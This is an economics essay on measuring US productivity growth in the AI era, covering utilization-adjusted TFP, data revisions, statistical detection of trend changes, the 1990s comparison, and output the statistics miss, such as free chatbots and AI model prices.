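The method can still work during a hiring freeze, because the model describes a firm that must meet rising demand with a fixed staff. Such a firm should ask for both longer hours and more effort. Comin and colleagues show that the link between hours and effort fails in two situations.

In the first case, something changes the cost of hours relative to the cost of effort. France introduced a 35-hour workweek through laws passed in 1998 and 2000, and a new government weakened it after 2002. Hours per worker fell and then rose again for reasons unrelated to the business cycle, but the formula would treat both movements as changes in utilization.

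AI could have a similar effect without any law. Suppose a firm has ten people who each work 38 hours a week. AI takes over enough of the work that eight people can produce the same output, each working 40 hours with no more effort per hour. Ignoring the cost of the AI, and with labor's share at 0.6, the firm's raw TFP rises by about 10%. Because hours per worker have risen about 5%, the formula, with the coefficient for services, removes between 5 and 6 points as utilization, which is about half of a real improvement.

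If the remaining staff do work harder, removing the extra effort from TFP is correct, but that effort may not be temporary. The technology-company employees who took fewer breaks once they had AI may be an example.

The other failure comes from changes in who is employed. In Spain, the share of workers on temporary or part-time contracts fell from about 33% in 2006 to 26% in 2010. Because firms fired these workers first and they worked shorter hours, average hours per worker rose. The formula therefore implies that Spanish firms worked their staff harder during the Great Recession than in the boom before it, which isn't plausible. If American firms stop hiring and leave part-time jobs unfilled first, a milder version of the same error could appear. Calculating utilization industry by industry protects against shifts between industries but not against changes in the mix of workers within an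 industry.

Data centers create the opposite problem. Hours per worker can stand in for machine time because running machines at night usually requires people to work at night, but a data center runs all night with few staff. When a cloud company finds customers for idle servers, output rises and hours per worker don't, so the gain shows up in adjusted TFP as if it were new technology. Some economists have used electricity consumption as a proxy for machine time. Basu and colleagues rejected it for the whole economy because it ignores effort, but it would probably work better than hours for data centers.

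The coefficients are also old. Fernald replaced the original ones in 2014 with newer estimates, but their sample ended in 2005, before smartphones, widespread remote work and generative AI. If people who work from home vary their effort without changing their recorded hours, coefficients estimated from data ending in 2005 will not capture that variation.

### A change of filter that reversed a research finding

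Kurmann and Sims (2019), in *Revisions in Utilization-Adjusted TFP and Robust Identification of News Shocks*, compared versions of the series published between 2007 and 2016 over the same quarters, from 1947 to 2007. Raw TFP growth barely changed between the 2007 and 2016 versions, with a correlation of 0.93, but for adjusted TFP the correlation was only 0.58. The 2007 version of adjusted TFP tended to rise when output rose (a correlation of 0.53), while the 2016 version had almost no relation to output (0.07).

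They traced most of this to a change in how Fernald removed the trend from hours per worker. Until the end of 2013 he used a filter that kept only swings lasting between two and eight years. From May 2014 he removed only a slow-moving trend, which left the quarter-to-quarter ups and downs in the data. He brought in the newer coefficients at the same time, so the two economists used his code to test each change separately. Estimated utilization growth had a correlation of 0.90 with the 2007 version when they changed only the coefficients, and 0.59 when they changed only the filter.

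The change mattered for research on whether good news about future technology drives business cycles. With the 2007 version, such news raised consumption but at first lowered hours worked, so it couldn't explain ordinary booms, in which both rise. With the 2016 version, consumption and hours rose together, which supports the view that such news could explain them. Kurmann and Sims don't think either version is clearly right.

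The quarterly figures are an especially unreliable guide to AI's effect. In the older San Francisco Fed table, estimated utilization fell at an annual rate of 2.4% in the last quarter of 2023, and adjusted TFP rose at a rate of 5.0%. American technology did not improve at a 5% rate that quarter, and it probably did not deteriorate at a 2% rate in the first half of 2026 either. Any error in the utilization estimate enters adjusted TFP with the opposite sign, so measurement error would make one rise sharply while the other fell.

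### Labor hoarding

Labor hoarding means keeping staff a firm doesn't currently need. Firms do it because they expect to need those workers' skills again and because replacing people is expensive.

Suppose a firm has 100 employees on 40 hours a week and its orders fall by 10%. It keeps everyone on the same hours, so output per hour falls by 10%. Over the next two years ten people leave and the firm doesn't replace them. Orders stay at the lower level, and the remaining 90 people fill them on the same 40 hours a week. Output per hour has risen 11% from its low without any new technology. Growth accounting attributes about 4 points of that to capital deepening, because the same machines are spread over fewer hours, and most of the rest to raw TFP.

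Whether the utilization adjustment removes the TFP part depends on how the firm set its idle staff's hours. If it cut everyone to 38 hours in the slump and went back to 40 as people left, hours per worker rise, and the formula includes an estimated rise in effort too. If it kept everyone on a 40-hour salary, hours per worker don't change, and all of the roughly 6 points count as better technology. In both cases the 4 points of capital deepening stay in labor productivity, because the adjustment applies only to TFP.

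Philip Luck's CSIS analysis attributes the recent pickup to the release of hoarded labor. It treats the weak adjusted TFP figures as separate support because utilization is "a different cyclical margin" from hours. This evidence is less separate than that, because in the model behind the adjustment a hoarded worker is one putting in little effort. Releasing hoarded labor is therefore a rise in utilization, though the formula may measure only part of it.

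The dates also fit poorly. If firms were releasing surplus staff from 2022 on, as Luck argues, utilization should have been rising in 2023, but the estimate published for that year shows it falling. Perhaps most of the surplus staff worked fixed hours and the formula missed them. Adjusted TFP growth since 2023 would then still include some gains from releasing them, and the true figure would be even lower. Or the release may have been smaller than Luck thinks.

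Hoarding also lowers productivity before releasing the surplus staff raises it, so the two effects cancel over a period that includes both. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' estimate of 2.3% annual labor productivity growth since the end of 2019, published in December 2026, covers both the pandemic build-up of surplus staff and its release. Hoarding alone therefore can't explain why growth has been 0.8 points a year faster than in the previous business cycle. Firms would also have to be running with fewer people than they consider normal, in which case they will eventually have to hire, and some of the gain will reverse.

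### Checks a forecaster can run

The estimate can be checked against surveys of capacity utilization. The Census Bureau asks American plants for their current output as a share of the most they could reasonably produce with the machinery they have. The answer doesn't depend on who works part-time or on what overtime costs. Comin and colleagues used such surveys in place of hours per worker. For Europe from 2008 to 2012, the standard methods show TFP collapsing and then recovering quickly, while the survey-based series shows a slight, gradual decline. The results differed much less for the United States, where the two measures moved fairly closely together.

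That is some comfort, but their American data end in 2020, and the survey has little coverage outside manufacturing. It also relies on managers' own ideas of full capacity. The survey is best compared with the manufacturing part of the utilization estimate. If factory managers report no increase in capacity use over the year to mid-2026 while the formula shows a large one, a forecaster should discount the 1.5%. If the two agree, the remaining doubt is about services, where the coefficient is weakest.

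Windows of several years help because utilization can't rise forever. Its average growth from 1947 to 2007 was between -0.03% and -0.08% a year in all four versions that Kurmann and Sims examined, so raw and adjusted TFP grow at nearly the same rate over long periods. Kurmann and Sims handled the revision problem similarly, by looking for whatever best explained adjusted TFP at a long horizon, and their results held up under the revisions. A one-year window is too short. Luck quoted adjusted growth of 0.07% for the year to the first quarter of 2026, and the next quarter's release put the annual figure at -0.42%.

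It also makes the formula testable. If firms worked their staff and machines 1.5% harder over the past year, utilization should fall back within a few years and pull down raw TFP growth. If estimated utilization stays high, workweeks have more likely lengthened for some other reason.

The simplest check is to cut the utilization estimate in half and see what changes. Half is reasonable because lowering the coefficient outside manufacturing by one standard error would cut it by more than half. The middle row uses the rough split of Li's numbers from the previous section.

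| TFP growth, % a year | No adjustment | Half | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year to 2023 Q4 (older data) | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 2023 Q1 to 2026 Q2 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Year to 2026 Q2 (August 2026 data) | 1.1 | 0.3 | -0.4 |

The fall in TFP in the latest year disappears if utilization actually rose by 72% of the estimate or less. If utilization instead rose by 50% more than estimated, TFP fell by 1.2% in a year when output grew at a normal pace. That is hard to believe, so the estimate seems more likely to be too high than too low. Over the longer window, TFP growth differs by only 0.4 percentage points between no adjustment and a full one. With half the adjustment, the long-run rule of thumb implies labor productivity growth of about 2.0% a year.

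## Allowing for noise, revisions and late recognition

The first published value of labor productivity is provisional, even though the measure needs no estimate of effort and so looks like the firmest of the three. The Bureau of Labor Statistics revised growth for the third quarter of 2026 from an annual rate of 3.6% to 4.9%, but growth over the year to that quarter rose only from 2.1% to 2.4%. The quarterly figure changed more because an annual rate multiplies a quarter's growth, and any error in it, by about four.

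The four quarters before that moved too:

| Quarter | First estimate, % | Estimates in between | Latest, % | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 Q3 | 4.9 | 5.2 | 4.5 | Hours, then output |
| 2025 Q4 | 2.8 | 1.8, 1.6 | 1.2 | Output |
| 2026 Q1 | 0.8 | 0.3, 0.8 | 1.4 | Output |
| 2026 Q2 | 1.4 | none | 2.1 | Output |
| 2026 Q3 | 3.6 | none | 4.9 | Output |

The first quarter of 2026 is the oddest case. In June the Bureau of Labor Statistics cut its estimate of productivity growth from 0.8% to 0.3%. It raised the estimate back to 0.8% in August, and the figure has stood at 1.4% since November. Estimated hours hardly changed over that period.

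These movements are close to normal. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes three regular estimates for each quarter: one within 40 days of the quarter's end, another about 30 days later and a third about 60 days after that. For quarters from 2001 to 2025, the third estimate was between 1.1 points lower and 1.4 points higher than the first about 80% of the time. The estimate for the fourth quarter of 2025 fell by 1.2 points, just outside that range. The third estimate isn't final either, and the figure for that quarter has since fallen by another 0.4 points.

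Over the same months, the growth rate since the end of 2019 only went from 2.0% to 2.3%. A shorter window can mislead. For example, Brynjolfsson's figure of about 2.7% for 2025 was close to the bureau's first estimate of growth over the four quarters of that year, 2.8%, which the bureau has since revised to 2.4%.

### Output revisions and hours revisions

The output data come from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles GDP. It publishes its first estimate about a month after the quarter ends, when it still has to guess at many of the figures, and its second a month later. The revised productivity figures come out about two weeks after the second GDP estimate, so forecasters can work out most of the revision in advance. Economists polled by Reuters in March expected the estimate of productivity growth for the last quarter of 2025 to drop from 2.8% to 2.0%, and it dropped to 1.8%.

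Every September the GDP statisticians also revise several past years. Their update of September 30, 2026 revised output as far back as 2021. As a result, the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised productivity growth by 0.2 points in each of the next-to-last and last full years, to 3.2% for 2024 and 2.3% for 2025, and lowered it by 0.1 points to 2.0% for 2023. The same update cut 2025 productivity growth for nonfinancial corporations from 2.9% to 2.1%. Statisticians calculate corporate output from costs and incomes instead of from GDP, so a revision can move the two measures in opposite directions.

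Data on hours come mainly from a monthly survey of employers. The bureau subtracts paid time off, adds off-the-clock work, and uses a household survey for the self-employed. The employer survey is a sample, and once a year statisticians correct it against a nearly complete count of jobs from unemployment-insurance tax records.

In March 2026 that correction lowered hours in every quarter from the second of 2024 to the third of 2025. Output stayed the same, so productivity rose. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the correction and growth in the final quarter of 2025 together raised annual productivity growth for the whole business cycle from 2.0% to 2.2%. By the third quarter of 2025, the corrected level of productivity was about 0.7% higher than in the Bureau's older table, *Labor productivity, output, and hours worked indexes, nonfarm business*, so the correction to hours added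 a little over 0.1 percentage points a year to growth since 2019.

For anyone looking for a change in trend, the March correction to hours matters more than the larger revisions to output, because it moved six quarters in a row in the same direction. The second and third estimates of output mostly move one quarter at a time, in either direction. Sometimes both kinds of revision affect the same quarter. In January 2026 the data showed productivity falling at a 2.1% rate in the first quarter of 2025. Removing the overcounted hours reduced the decline to 0.9%, and the September output update reduced it to 0.1%.

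### How a revision reaches TFP

In the growth-accounting identity, an extra point of output growth adds a full point to growth in labor productivity, raw TFP and adjusted TFP. A point less growth in hours also adds a full point to labor productivity growth, but it adds only 0.6 points, labor's share, to raw TFP growth.

What happens to adjusted TFP depends on why hours were too high. If the survey counted too many workers, hours per worker stay the same and so does the utilization estimate. If it had the workweek too long, estimated utilization falls as well. With the rough rule that 1% in hours per worker moves utilization by 1.5%, the effects are:

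| Revision to annual growth | Labor productivity | Raw TFP | Utilization-adjusted TFP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 point higher | +1.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Hours 1 point lower, fewer workers | +1.0 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Hours 1 point lower, shorter workweeks | +1.0 | +0.6 | about +2.1 |

New output and hours data raised estimated TFP growth for 2024 by 0.2 percentage points, to 1.5%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Revised total factor productivity 2024* (2025).

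The San Francisco Fed's August 2026 TFP table predates the September output update, in which the bureau raised business output growth for the second quarter of 2026 from 1.6% to 2.4%. If the San Francisco Fed's output figure rises as much and nothing else changes, the fall in adjusted TFP that quarter shrinks from 2.2% to 1.4%. But the update moved growth from late 2025 to early 2026 and left business output growth over the four quarters at 2.5%, so it probably won't change the -0.4% for the year much.

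### How long a faster trend takes to show

Productivity growth would vary from quarter to quarter even if it were measured perfectly. YCharts' *US Productivity* (2026), a financial data site's copy of the official series, lists quarterly growth rates back to 2013. From the second quarter of 2013 to the end of 2019, a period without a recession, growth averaged 1.4% with a standard deviation of 2.2 points, and productivity fell in eight of the 27 quarters.

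Suppose the trend has risen from 1.5% a year, the rate of the previous business cycle, to 2.5%. If each quarter's deviation from trend is independent of the others, the average of $n$ quarters has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a single quarter. An average that sits a distance $\delta$ above the old trend becomes significant at the usual 5% level when

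$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2 = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 2.2}{1}\right)^2 \approx 19$$

Nineteen quarters is almost five years, and even then the test detects the change only about half the time, because half of all 19-quarter averages will be below 2.5%. Raising the chance of detection to four in five means replacing 1.96 with 2.8, which doubles the wait.

| Rise in trend growth | Quarters for an even chance | Quarters for a four-in-five chance |
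|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 19 | 38 |
| 0.5 points | 75 | 152 |
| 0.15 points | 827 | 1,687 |

The effect in the last row is roughly Furman's guess at AI's yearly contribution since 2023. Detecting an effect of that size in the economy-wide series would take two centuries of data. For AI's effect to show up in the total within a forecaster's horizon, it has to be close to a full percentage point.

The independence assumption is roughly right for neighboring quarters. Their correlation in the 2013–2019 data is about -0.15, probably because a sale delayed past the end of one quarter is counted in the next. If the correlation is $\rho$ and fades steadily with distance, the number of quarters needed is multiplied by $(1+\rho)/(1-\rho)$. A correlation of -0.15 reduces the 19 quarters to 14, and a correlation of +0.3 raises them to 35.

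Slower swings are harder to average out. If firms take four years to run down surplus staff, productivity growth stays above trend throughout, and averaging over those years doesn't remove the effect. Seven years of data are too few to show whether such swings are common.

The test's result for the present depends on the starting date. Growth over the 15 quarters since the beginning of 2023 averages about 2.8%, which is 2.3 standard errors above the old trend of 1.5% and passes the test. Starting a year earlier includes the steep fall of early 2022 and lowers the average to 1.9%, less than one standard error above the old trend. Neither start is neutral, because 2022 was partly a correction of the jump in 2020 and the years since are partly a recovery from 2022. The rate since the end of 2019, 2.3%, covers the jump, the correction and the recovery, but it includes quarters with much larger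 swings than the 2.2-point standard deviation allows for. On these numbers alone, I think a faster trend is more likely than not, though hardly settled.

### A model that sorts quarters into fast and slow periods

Fixed start dates are the weak point of that test, and a regime-switching model avoids them. San Francisco Fed economists Hamza Abdelrahman and Andrew Foerster use one that treats the trend as stable for long stretches, with occasional jumps between a fast and a slow rate. In its simplest form, growth in quarter $t$ is

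$$g_t = \mu_{s_t} + \varepsilon_t$$

where $s_t$ is either fast or slow, $\mu$ is the trend rate that goes with it, and $\varepsilon_t$ is temporary noise. Nobody observes $s_t$. The model infers its probability from the growth rates and from how rarely the trend has switched in the past.

With invented settings of 2.5% for fast, 1.5% for slow and noise of 2.2 points, the odds of being in a fast period change each quarter by a factor of

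$$\exp\left[\frac{(\mu_{\text{fast}}-\mu_{\text{slow}})(g_t-\bar\mu)}{\sigma^2}\right]$$

where $\bar\mu$ is the midpoint, 2%. Starting from 50%, the first estimate for the last quarter of 2025, 2.8%, moves the probability up to 54%. The current estimate of 1.2% moves it down to 46%. The revision turned weak evidence for a boom into equally weak evidence against one.

Under the same settings, someone who knew that any switch must have come at the start of 2023 would be nearly 90% sure of a fast period by the end of 2025. Abdelrahman and Foerster get 57% from labor productivity. Their settings differ, but much of the gap probably arises because their model has to estimate the date of the switch and, based on past data, treats switches as rare. Their 21% from TFP depends on the utilization estimate and shares its problems.

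The model also gives clearer results for the past than it can for the present, because it uses the whole sample to estimate any past quarter. Its estimate for 1995, for example, draws on data from the boom that followed. To remove that advantage, the two economists reran the model with data ending in 1997. The probability of a fast period was rising in 1996 and 1997 on both measures, more strongly for labor productivity than for TFP, though neither measure gave certainty. They see the resemblance to today as grounds for cautious optimism.

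The rerun used today's revised figures for the 1990s, so the uncertainty in 1997 was greater than it shows. It also covers only one episode, which is already known to have ended in a boom. A mixed signal is encouraging only if it appears less often before false starts than before booms, and the rerun gives no figure for how often it appears before false starts.

### How economists recognized the 1990s surge

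In *The AI Moment?*, a San Francisco Fed speech from February 17, 2026, Mary Daly recalls that as the productivity surge of 1996–2004 was beginning, businesses were investing heavily in computers and software with little effect on measured productivity. The data arriving in 1995 and 1996 showed no pickup, but later revisions showed that productivity had begun to accelerate before 1995.

The delay mattered because the Federal Reserve had to set interest rates in the meantime. Unemployment was low, policymakers worried about inflation, and standard models implied that rates should rise. Alan Greenspan, the Fed's chairman, distrusted the official productivity figures because they didn't fit the surge in technology investment. In September 1996 he argued that more detailed data were starting to show a pickup in productivity, which was helping to hold down inflation. He also listened to executives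 at a time when retailers were using inventory systems to shrink their warehouses and trucking companies were using GPS to cut empty trips. The Fed did not rush to raise rates, and the boom continued.

This story shows that first estimates can miss a turn by years and that revisions can be upward. That is a narrower lesson than the one people often draw, which is to trust company reports over the statistics. Growth for 2024 has fit the pattern so far, with this year's two large revisions raising it from 2.8% to 3.2%. But Greenspan's call is famous because it proved right. A chairman who discounted weak productivity data in every investment boom would sometimes have been wrong, and Daly's own view in February was that AI automated steps, such as reviewing loan documents, without yet changing how whole businesses work.

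### How far the 1990s comparison holds

The comparison is based on the gap between the measures. Abdelrahman and Foerster find that labor productivity began to pull away from adjusted TFP in about mid-1996, as it has in recent years. Firms were investing heavily in a new technology in both periods.

Philip Luck of CSIS objects that the late 1990s and today differ in output and hours. Output grew about 5% a year from 1995 to 2000, compared with a norm of 3%, and productivity rose with it. Today output is growing at about its old pace and hours have slowed, which he says looks more like the jobless recovery after 2009. He also rejects a comparison with the quieter years of the personal computer, 1987 to 1995, because hours were rising then too.

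He writes that hours are falling, but in the December 2026 data they rose 0.2% over the year, and they have grown 0.4% a year since the end of 2019. The contrast with the 1990s still holds, because output then grew 5% a year and productivity around 3%, which implies that hours grew about 2%.

Slow growth in hours is less clearly evidence against a technology boom, because hours depend on the supply of workers as well as on firms' demand for them. With hours growing at today's 0.4%, even productivity growth at the 3.3% rate of 1996–2004 would produce output growth of only 3.7%, so 5% is too high a bar. But if a shortage of workers fully explained the slow growth in hours, pay should be rising quickly. Real hourly compensation rose only 0.7% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, while productivity rose 2.4%. High inflation explains some of that gap, since pay adjusts slowly to prices.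 Still, the figures suggest that firms don't want many more hours, which is consistent with both Luck's account of surplus staff and AI doing some of the work.

The objection therefore weakens the 1990s comparison but doesn't show that the pickup is temporary. Output growth would help distinguish the two explanations. If Luck is right, hours should recover while output keeps growing at its old pace. If a new technology is behind the pickup, output growth should eventually rise above that pace, as it did from the start in the 1990s. Output grew at a 4.9% rate in the third quarter of 2026, the first hint of such a rise in a while, but that is one quarter, and growth over the year was 2.6%.

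Abdelrahman and Foerster line up 2022 with 1994, so late 2026 corresponds to late 1998. By late 1998 the earlier boom was well under way, and revised data show that TFP growth had picked up too. If adjusted TFP stays flat for perhaps another year or two, allowing for late revisions, the present will no longer resemble the 1990s in the respect that makes the comparison hopeful.

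## Estimating output the statistics miss: lessons from the slowdown after 2004

Revisions only correct estimates of output that statisticians already try to count. They won't add the missing output if AI gives people things the accounts leave out, or improves products faster than price indexes show. Economists debated in the 2010s whether statistics were missing output in these ways, and forecasters can use their work to estimate how much might be missed now.

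American labor productivity grew 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004 and only 1.3% a year from 2005 to late 2015. During the second period people acquired smartphones, online maps, video sites and social networks, many of them free, so the slowdown looked like an illusion to many observers. The usual claim is that statistics miss some productivity gains, "probably by more than we did in the past", as Fortune's *The Productivity Paradox* put it in an editor's notes from a 2015 discussion between former Treasury secretary Larry Summers and economist Glenn Hubbard. Harvard's Martin Feldstein went further in 2017, writing that official data provide "at best a lower bound" on true growth, according to Sichel, an economist at Wellesley College.

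### How much output had to be missing

*Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown* (Syverson, 2017) estimates how much output the statistics would have to miss for the slowdown to be an illusion. In the working paper behind that article, Syverson (2016) calculated that quarterly productivity growth across the economy had fallen by 0.324 percentage points, which compounds to about 15% over 43 quarters. Without the slowdown, GDP in 2015 would have been $2.7 trillion higher, or $8,400 for every American. In later slides, Syverson raised the figure to about $3 trillion. This missing output would have to be on top of whatever the statistics already missed in 2004.

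He checked this in four ways, first by comparing countries. If uncounted digital products caused the slowdown, it should have been worst where people use or make the most digital technology. Productivity growth fell in 29 of 30 countries with data, by 1.2 points a year on average, but the size of the fall was unrelated to the share of households with broadband. It was weakly related to the digital industries' share of output, but only because of Ireland. The check is imprecise, however. The broadband coefficient is almost zero, but its standard error is 0.008 points a year for each percentage point of households, so the data would still allow a difference in slowdown of about 0.8 points a year between two countries 50 points apart in broadband use.

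Syverson's second check used consumer surplus, which is what people would have paid for something beyond what they did pay. Most of the studies he collected, updated to 2015, put the surplus from broadband between $17 billion and $132 billion a year. The largest estimate is based on the value of people's time. It treats the 10.8 hours a day that Americans spend on neither work nor personal care as leisure worth $21.90 an hour, the average after-tax wage. It then attributes 3% of the combined value of income and leisure to the internet, or about $3,850 a year for each person with broadband at home. By this estimate, the spread of broadband after 2004 created $842 billion of new surplus, which is less than a third of the missing output even though Syverson chose assumptions that would make the number large.

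For the third check, he calculated how much the digital industries would have had to grow to explain the shortfall. He defined them broadly, as computer manufacturing, computer services and the whole information sector, which includes film studios and phone companies. Their real output grew by about $545 billion between 2004 and 2015. To account for the missing $2.7 trillion as well, they would have had to raise output per worker by 363% in 11 years. Output per worker in durable-goods manufacturing, which led the 1995–2004 boom, rose 83% in that period.

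The last check compares GDP with gross domestic income, which should equal GDP but is calculated from different records. Income exceeded output by an average of 0.4% of GDP a year after 2004, as might happen if companies were paying workers to make things they then gave away. But the gap opened in 1998, during the boom, and widened when profits were high rather than when pay was. This is the weakest of the four checks because a company that pays people to build a free product books a loss that offsets their wages, so total income need not exceed output.

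### Why the errors have to grow

Suppose the statistics miss $b$ points of growth every year. Measured growth $g^m$ is then true growth $g$ minus $b$, and between two periods

$$\Delta g^m = \Delta g - \Delta b$$

An error in measured growth that stays the same from year to year doesn't change the size of the slowdown. Mismeasurement can explain a slowdown of 1.5 percentage points only if the statistics began to miss 1.5 points more annual growth than before.

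In *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?* (2016), Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf estimated the measurement errors before and after 2004. They replaced official prices for computers and communications equipment with research indexes that fall faster, then made rougher corrections for software and specialized equipment. They also added investment in intangibles such as training and branding, and made small adjustments for better internet access, online shopping, fracking and globalization.

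| Labor productivity growth, % a year | 1995–2004 | 2004–14 | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 3.26 | 1.44 | 1.82 |
| Computer and communications prices corrected | 3.53 | 1.57 | 1.96 |
| Software and specialized equipment also corrected | 3.64 | 1.63 | 2.01 |
| More intangible investment also counted | 3.75 | 1.62 | 2.13 |
| Other allowances added (approximate) | 3.65 | 1.72 | 1.93 |

Correcting for the missed output makes growth higher than published in each period and the slowdown slightly larger. The price indexes for computers became less accurate after 2004, but the United States had mostly stopped making computers. Domestic production of computers and communications equipment fell from 2.9% of business output in the late 1990s to 0.5% in 2014, so the larger error affected a much smaller share of output.

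Productivity growth also slowed after 2004 in about two-thirds of industries, including retailing, wholesaling and most of manufacturing, where statisticians measure output fairly well. Free apps missing from the statistics would explain little of the slowdown in those industries.

Free services added nothing to the correction. The accounts treat an ad-funded site as a supplier to advertisers, not to its users. Counting the content as household consumption would raise the level of GDP by about 0.5% but change annual productivity growth by less than 0.01 percentage points, because advertising is a small and stable share of the economy. A study that valued users' time found gains equivalent to 0.3 percentage points of business productivity growth a year. Byrne and colleagues left these gains out on principle, because a person watching videos at home combines a purchased connection with their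 own time, much as a parent does when playing with a soccer ball, and the accounts have never counted the value of that time.

That rule is reasonable for measuring productivity but poor for measuring welfare, and some of the dispute in the 2010s came from people answering different questions. The 0.3 points belong in an estimate of whether AI makes life better, but not in a forecast of tax revenue or wages, because a free video can't be taxed or used to pay staff.

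### Output that really was missing

Other research found large or growing errors. In *Missing Growth from Creative Destruction* (2019), Philippe Aghion and four co-authors studied the growth that statistics miss when a better product replaces an old one. Statisticians usually assume that the old product's price would have moved like those of surviving products. But the products that vanish are often the ones with the most improved replacements, so this assumption misses growth. The economists used the rate at which surviving businesses lose market share to estimate the missing growth at about half a percentage point a year from 1983 to 2013. The error rose only modestly after 2005, so it explains little of the slowdown.

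Fatih Guvenen and co-authors studied the profits that American multinationals book in low-tax countries. If a company designs a phone in California and assigns the patent to an Irish subsidiary, part of the value created in California never enters American GDP. Correcting for this raised productivity growth by about 0.1 points a year in 1994–2004 and 0.25 points in 2004–2008, and made no difference after that. This error did grow, but only for a few years and by a tenth of what the mismeasurement claim required.

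In a study published in 2019, Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers paid people to give up free services or asked what payment they would accept. The median person wanted about $17,500 to go without search engines for a year. Numbers like that show how much GDP leaves out, but the effect on growth depends on how fast the omitted value is rising. Brynjolfsson, Collis and other colleagues estimated that including Facebook would have added between 0.05 and 0.11 percentage points a year to a broader measure of growth.

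AI companies also hold valuable intellectual property, so offshore profits could again reduce measured American output, but only to the extent that the companies have moved ownership of that property abroad.

### Free chatbots

Most people who use chatbots don't pay for them. Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, cite about 15.5 million paying ChatGPT subscribers in May 2025 and an estimated 400 million weekly users, so about 4% of users were paying. These figures are out of date, but the accounting hasn't changed. A free answer adds nothing to household consumption, while the electricity and rented computing used to produce it count as costs, so a company with many free users looks less productive than one with few.

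How much free AI answers could add to measured growth depends on how they are valued. The following figures are all assumptions. If business output is $24 trillion a year and AI companies spend $20 billion a year serving American users for free, counting that service at cost, one of the methods Coyle and Poquiz list, would raise business output by 0.08%. Spread over the four years since ChatGPT appeared, that is 0.02 points of growth a year. If instead 150 million Americans each get $500 a year of value beyond what they pay, the total is $75 billion, or about 0.08 points of growth a year. Adding half a point a year would require about $3,200 of annual value per user, close to the most generous 2015 estimate for the entire internet.

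Even the $500 overstates the change in the error, because some chatbot use replaces another free service. When someone asks a chatbot a question they would once have typed into a search engine, only the improvement adds to the output the statistics miss.

If an accountant uses a free chatbot to finish a report sooner, the gain appears in the accounting firm's output or hours, as any other time saving would. The economy-wide total can therefore still be right, although Coyle and Poquiz point out that free use makes it harder to trace AI's contribution from one industry to another.

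They also describe cases in which AI lowers measured output while making people better off, such as a chatbot that replaces a paid consultation. Measured output and the consultant's hours both fall in that example, so output per hour can rise or fall.

### The price of a better model

For AI that people do pay for, statisticians calculate real output by dividing spending by a price index. The standard method, a matched-model index, tracks the price of the same product from month to month. Suppose an AI model sells at $10 for a million tokens (the word fragments by which AI companies bill), and a rival twice as capable is then released at the same price. If the old model's price doesn't change, the index shows no fall in prices, even though each dollar now buys more capability.

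The Federal Reserve (2026), in a note of May 22 on consumer software, describes why the method can work anyway. In a competitive market the old version has to become cheaper once a better one is available, and that discount tells the statisticians what the improvement is worth. AI companies have mostly not discounted old models in this way. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected 21,024 posted prices and compared a matched-model index with a hedonic one, which estimates the price of a given level of quality. The regression is

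$$\log p_{et} = \alpha + \beta\,\theta_e + \delta_t + \varepsilon_{et}$$

where $p_{et}$ is the price of listing $e$ in month $t$, $\theta_e$ is the model's capability, estimated from public benchmark scores, and $\delta_t$ shows how prices moved at constant capability. From January 2025 to July 2026 the matched-model index fell about 7% a year and the hedonic index about 40%. The average posted price actually rose slightly. All of the quality-adjusted decline came from better models entering at similar prices, and two months, February and September 2025, produced half of it.

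The 40% estimate is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. The benchmarks are part of the problem. Zhu flagged six of the ten that anchor the capability scale as possibly contaminated, meaning that models may have seen the questions in training. Dropping them hardly changed the ranking of models, but cut the estimated price decline by more than half under two of his three statistical treatments. A price index requires a measure of how much better one model is than another, which a ranking doesn't provide. *Counting AI*, a proposal from the Washington research organization Brookings, suggests using benchmark scores to adjust official software prices. Given Zhu's evidence, that could bring the benchmarks' faults into GDP.

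His index also stopped falling in 2026, with no significant change from January to July. It measures price per token. The price of a completed task is closer to what customers want, but his data were too thin to establish any quality-adjusted decline in it. Estimates that prices drop tenfold a year cover only the cheapest model able to reach a fixed score, while official statisticians need the prices of everything customers buy, including the newest and most expensive models.

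AI also affects price statistics when companies add it to existing software. Microsoft raised the price of its personal Office plan by 43% after holding it steady for a decade, which Madison365 cites as an example of AI features pushing up prices. The Richmond Fed reports that software, a little over 1% of consumer spending, added more than 0.15 percentage points to annual inflation in one month, a record. The consumer spending price index doesn't adjust software for quality, so statisticians may have counted some improvement as inflation. If half of software's contribution was improvement, they missed about 0.07 percentage points of growth in business output that year, assuming consumption is two-thirds of GDP and business output is three-quarters. Software has little weight in the consumer price index, where the Bureau of Labor Statistics gave software and accessories 0.027% in December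 2024.

Prices for business software investment are also erratic. FRED's *Gross Private Domestic Investment* (2026), a copy of the official series updated on April 30, shows them falling at an annual rate of 12.0% in the second quarter of 2025 and rising at 7.1% in the third. If software investment is 3% of business output (an assumed figure), overstating its price growth by the size of that 19.1-point swing would take almost 0.6 points off a quarter's measured annualized output growth.

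### AI that firms buy

Zhu's prices are mostly those that developers and businesses pay, and errors in measuring such purchases largely cancel out of GDP. Suppose a law firm sells $100 million of legal work and buys $10 million of AI services. The next year it pays the same $10 million for AI that is 50% better. Statisticians who miss the improvement understate the AI company's real output by $5 million. They also understate the law firm's real purchases by $5 million, which overstates its value added by the same amount.

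| Real value added, $ million | As measured | With AI quality counted |
|---|---|---|
| AI company | 10 | 15 |
| Law firm | 90 | 85 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

If a law firm buys AI from a company that buys nothing from anyone else, and the statistics miss an improvement in that AI, the economy-wide productivity figure is still right as long as statisticians measure the legal work correctly. But the AI company will look less productive than it is, and the law firm more productive. If the better AI also improves the legal advice and the price index for lawyers misses that, the economy-wide figure will be too low as well. This error is old, and it could grow in medicine, law and education.

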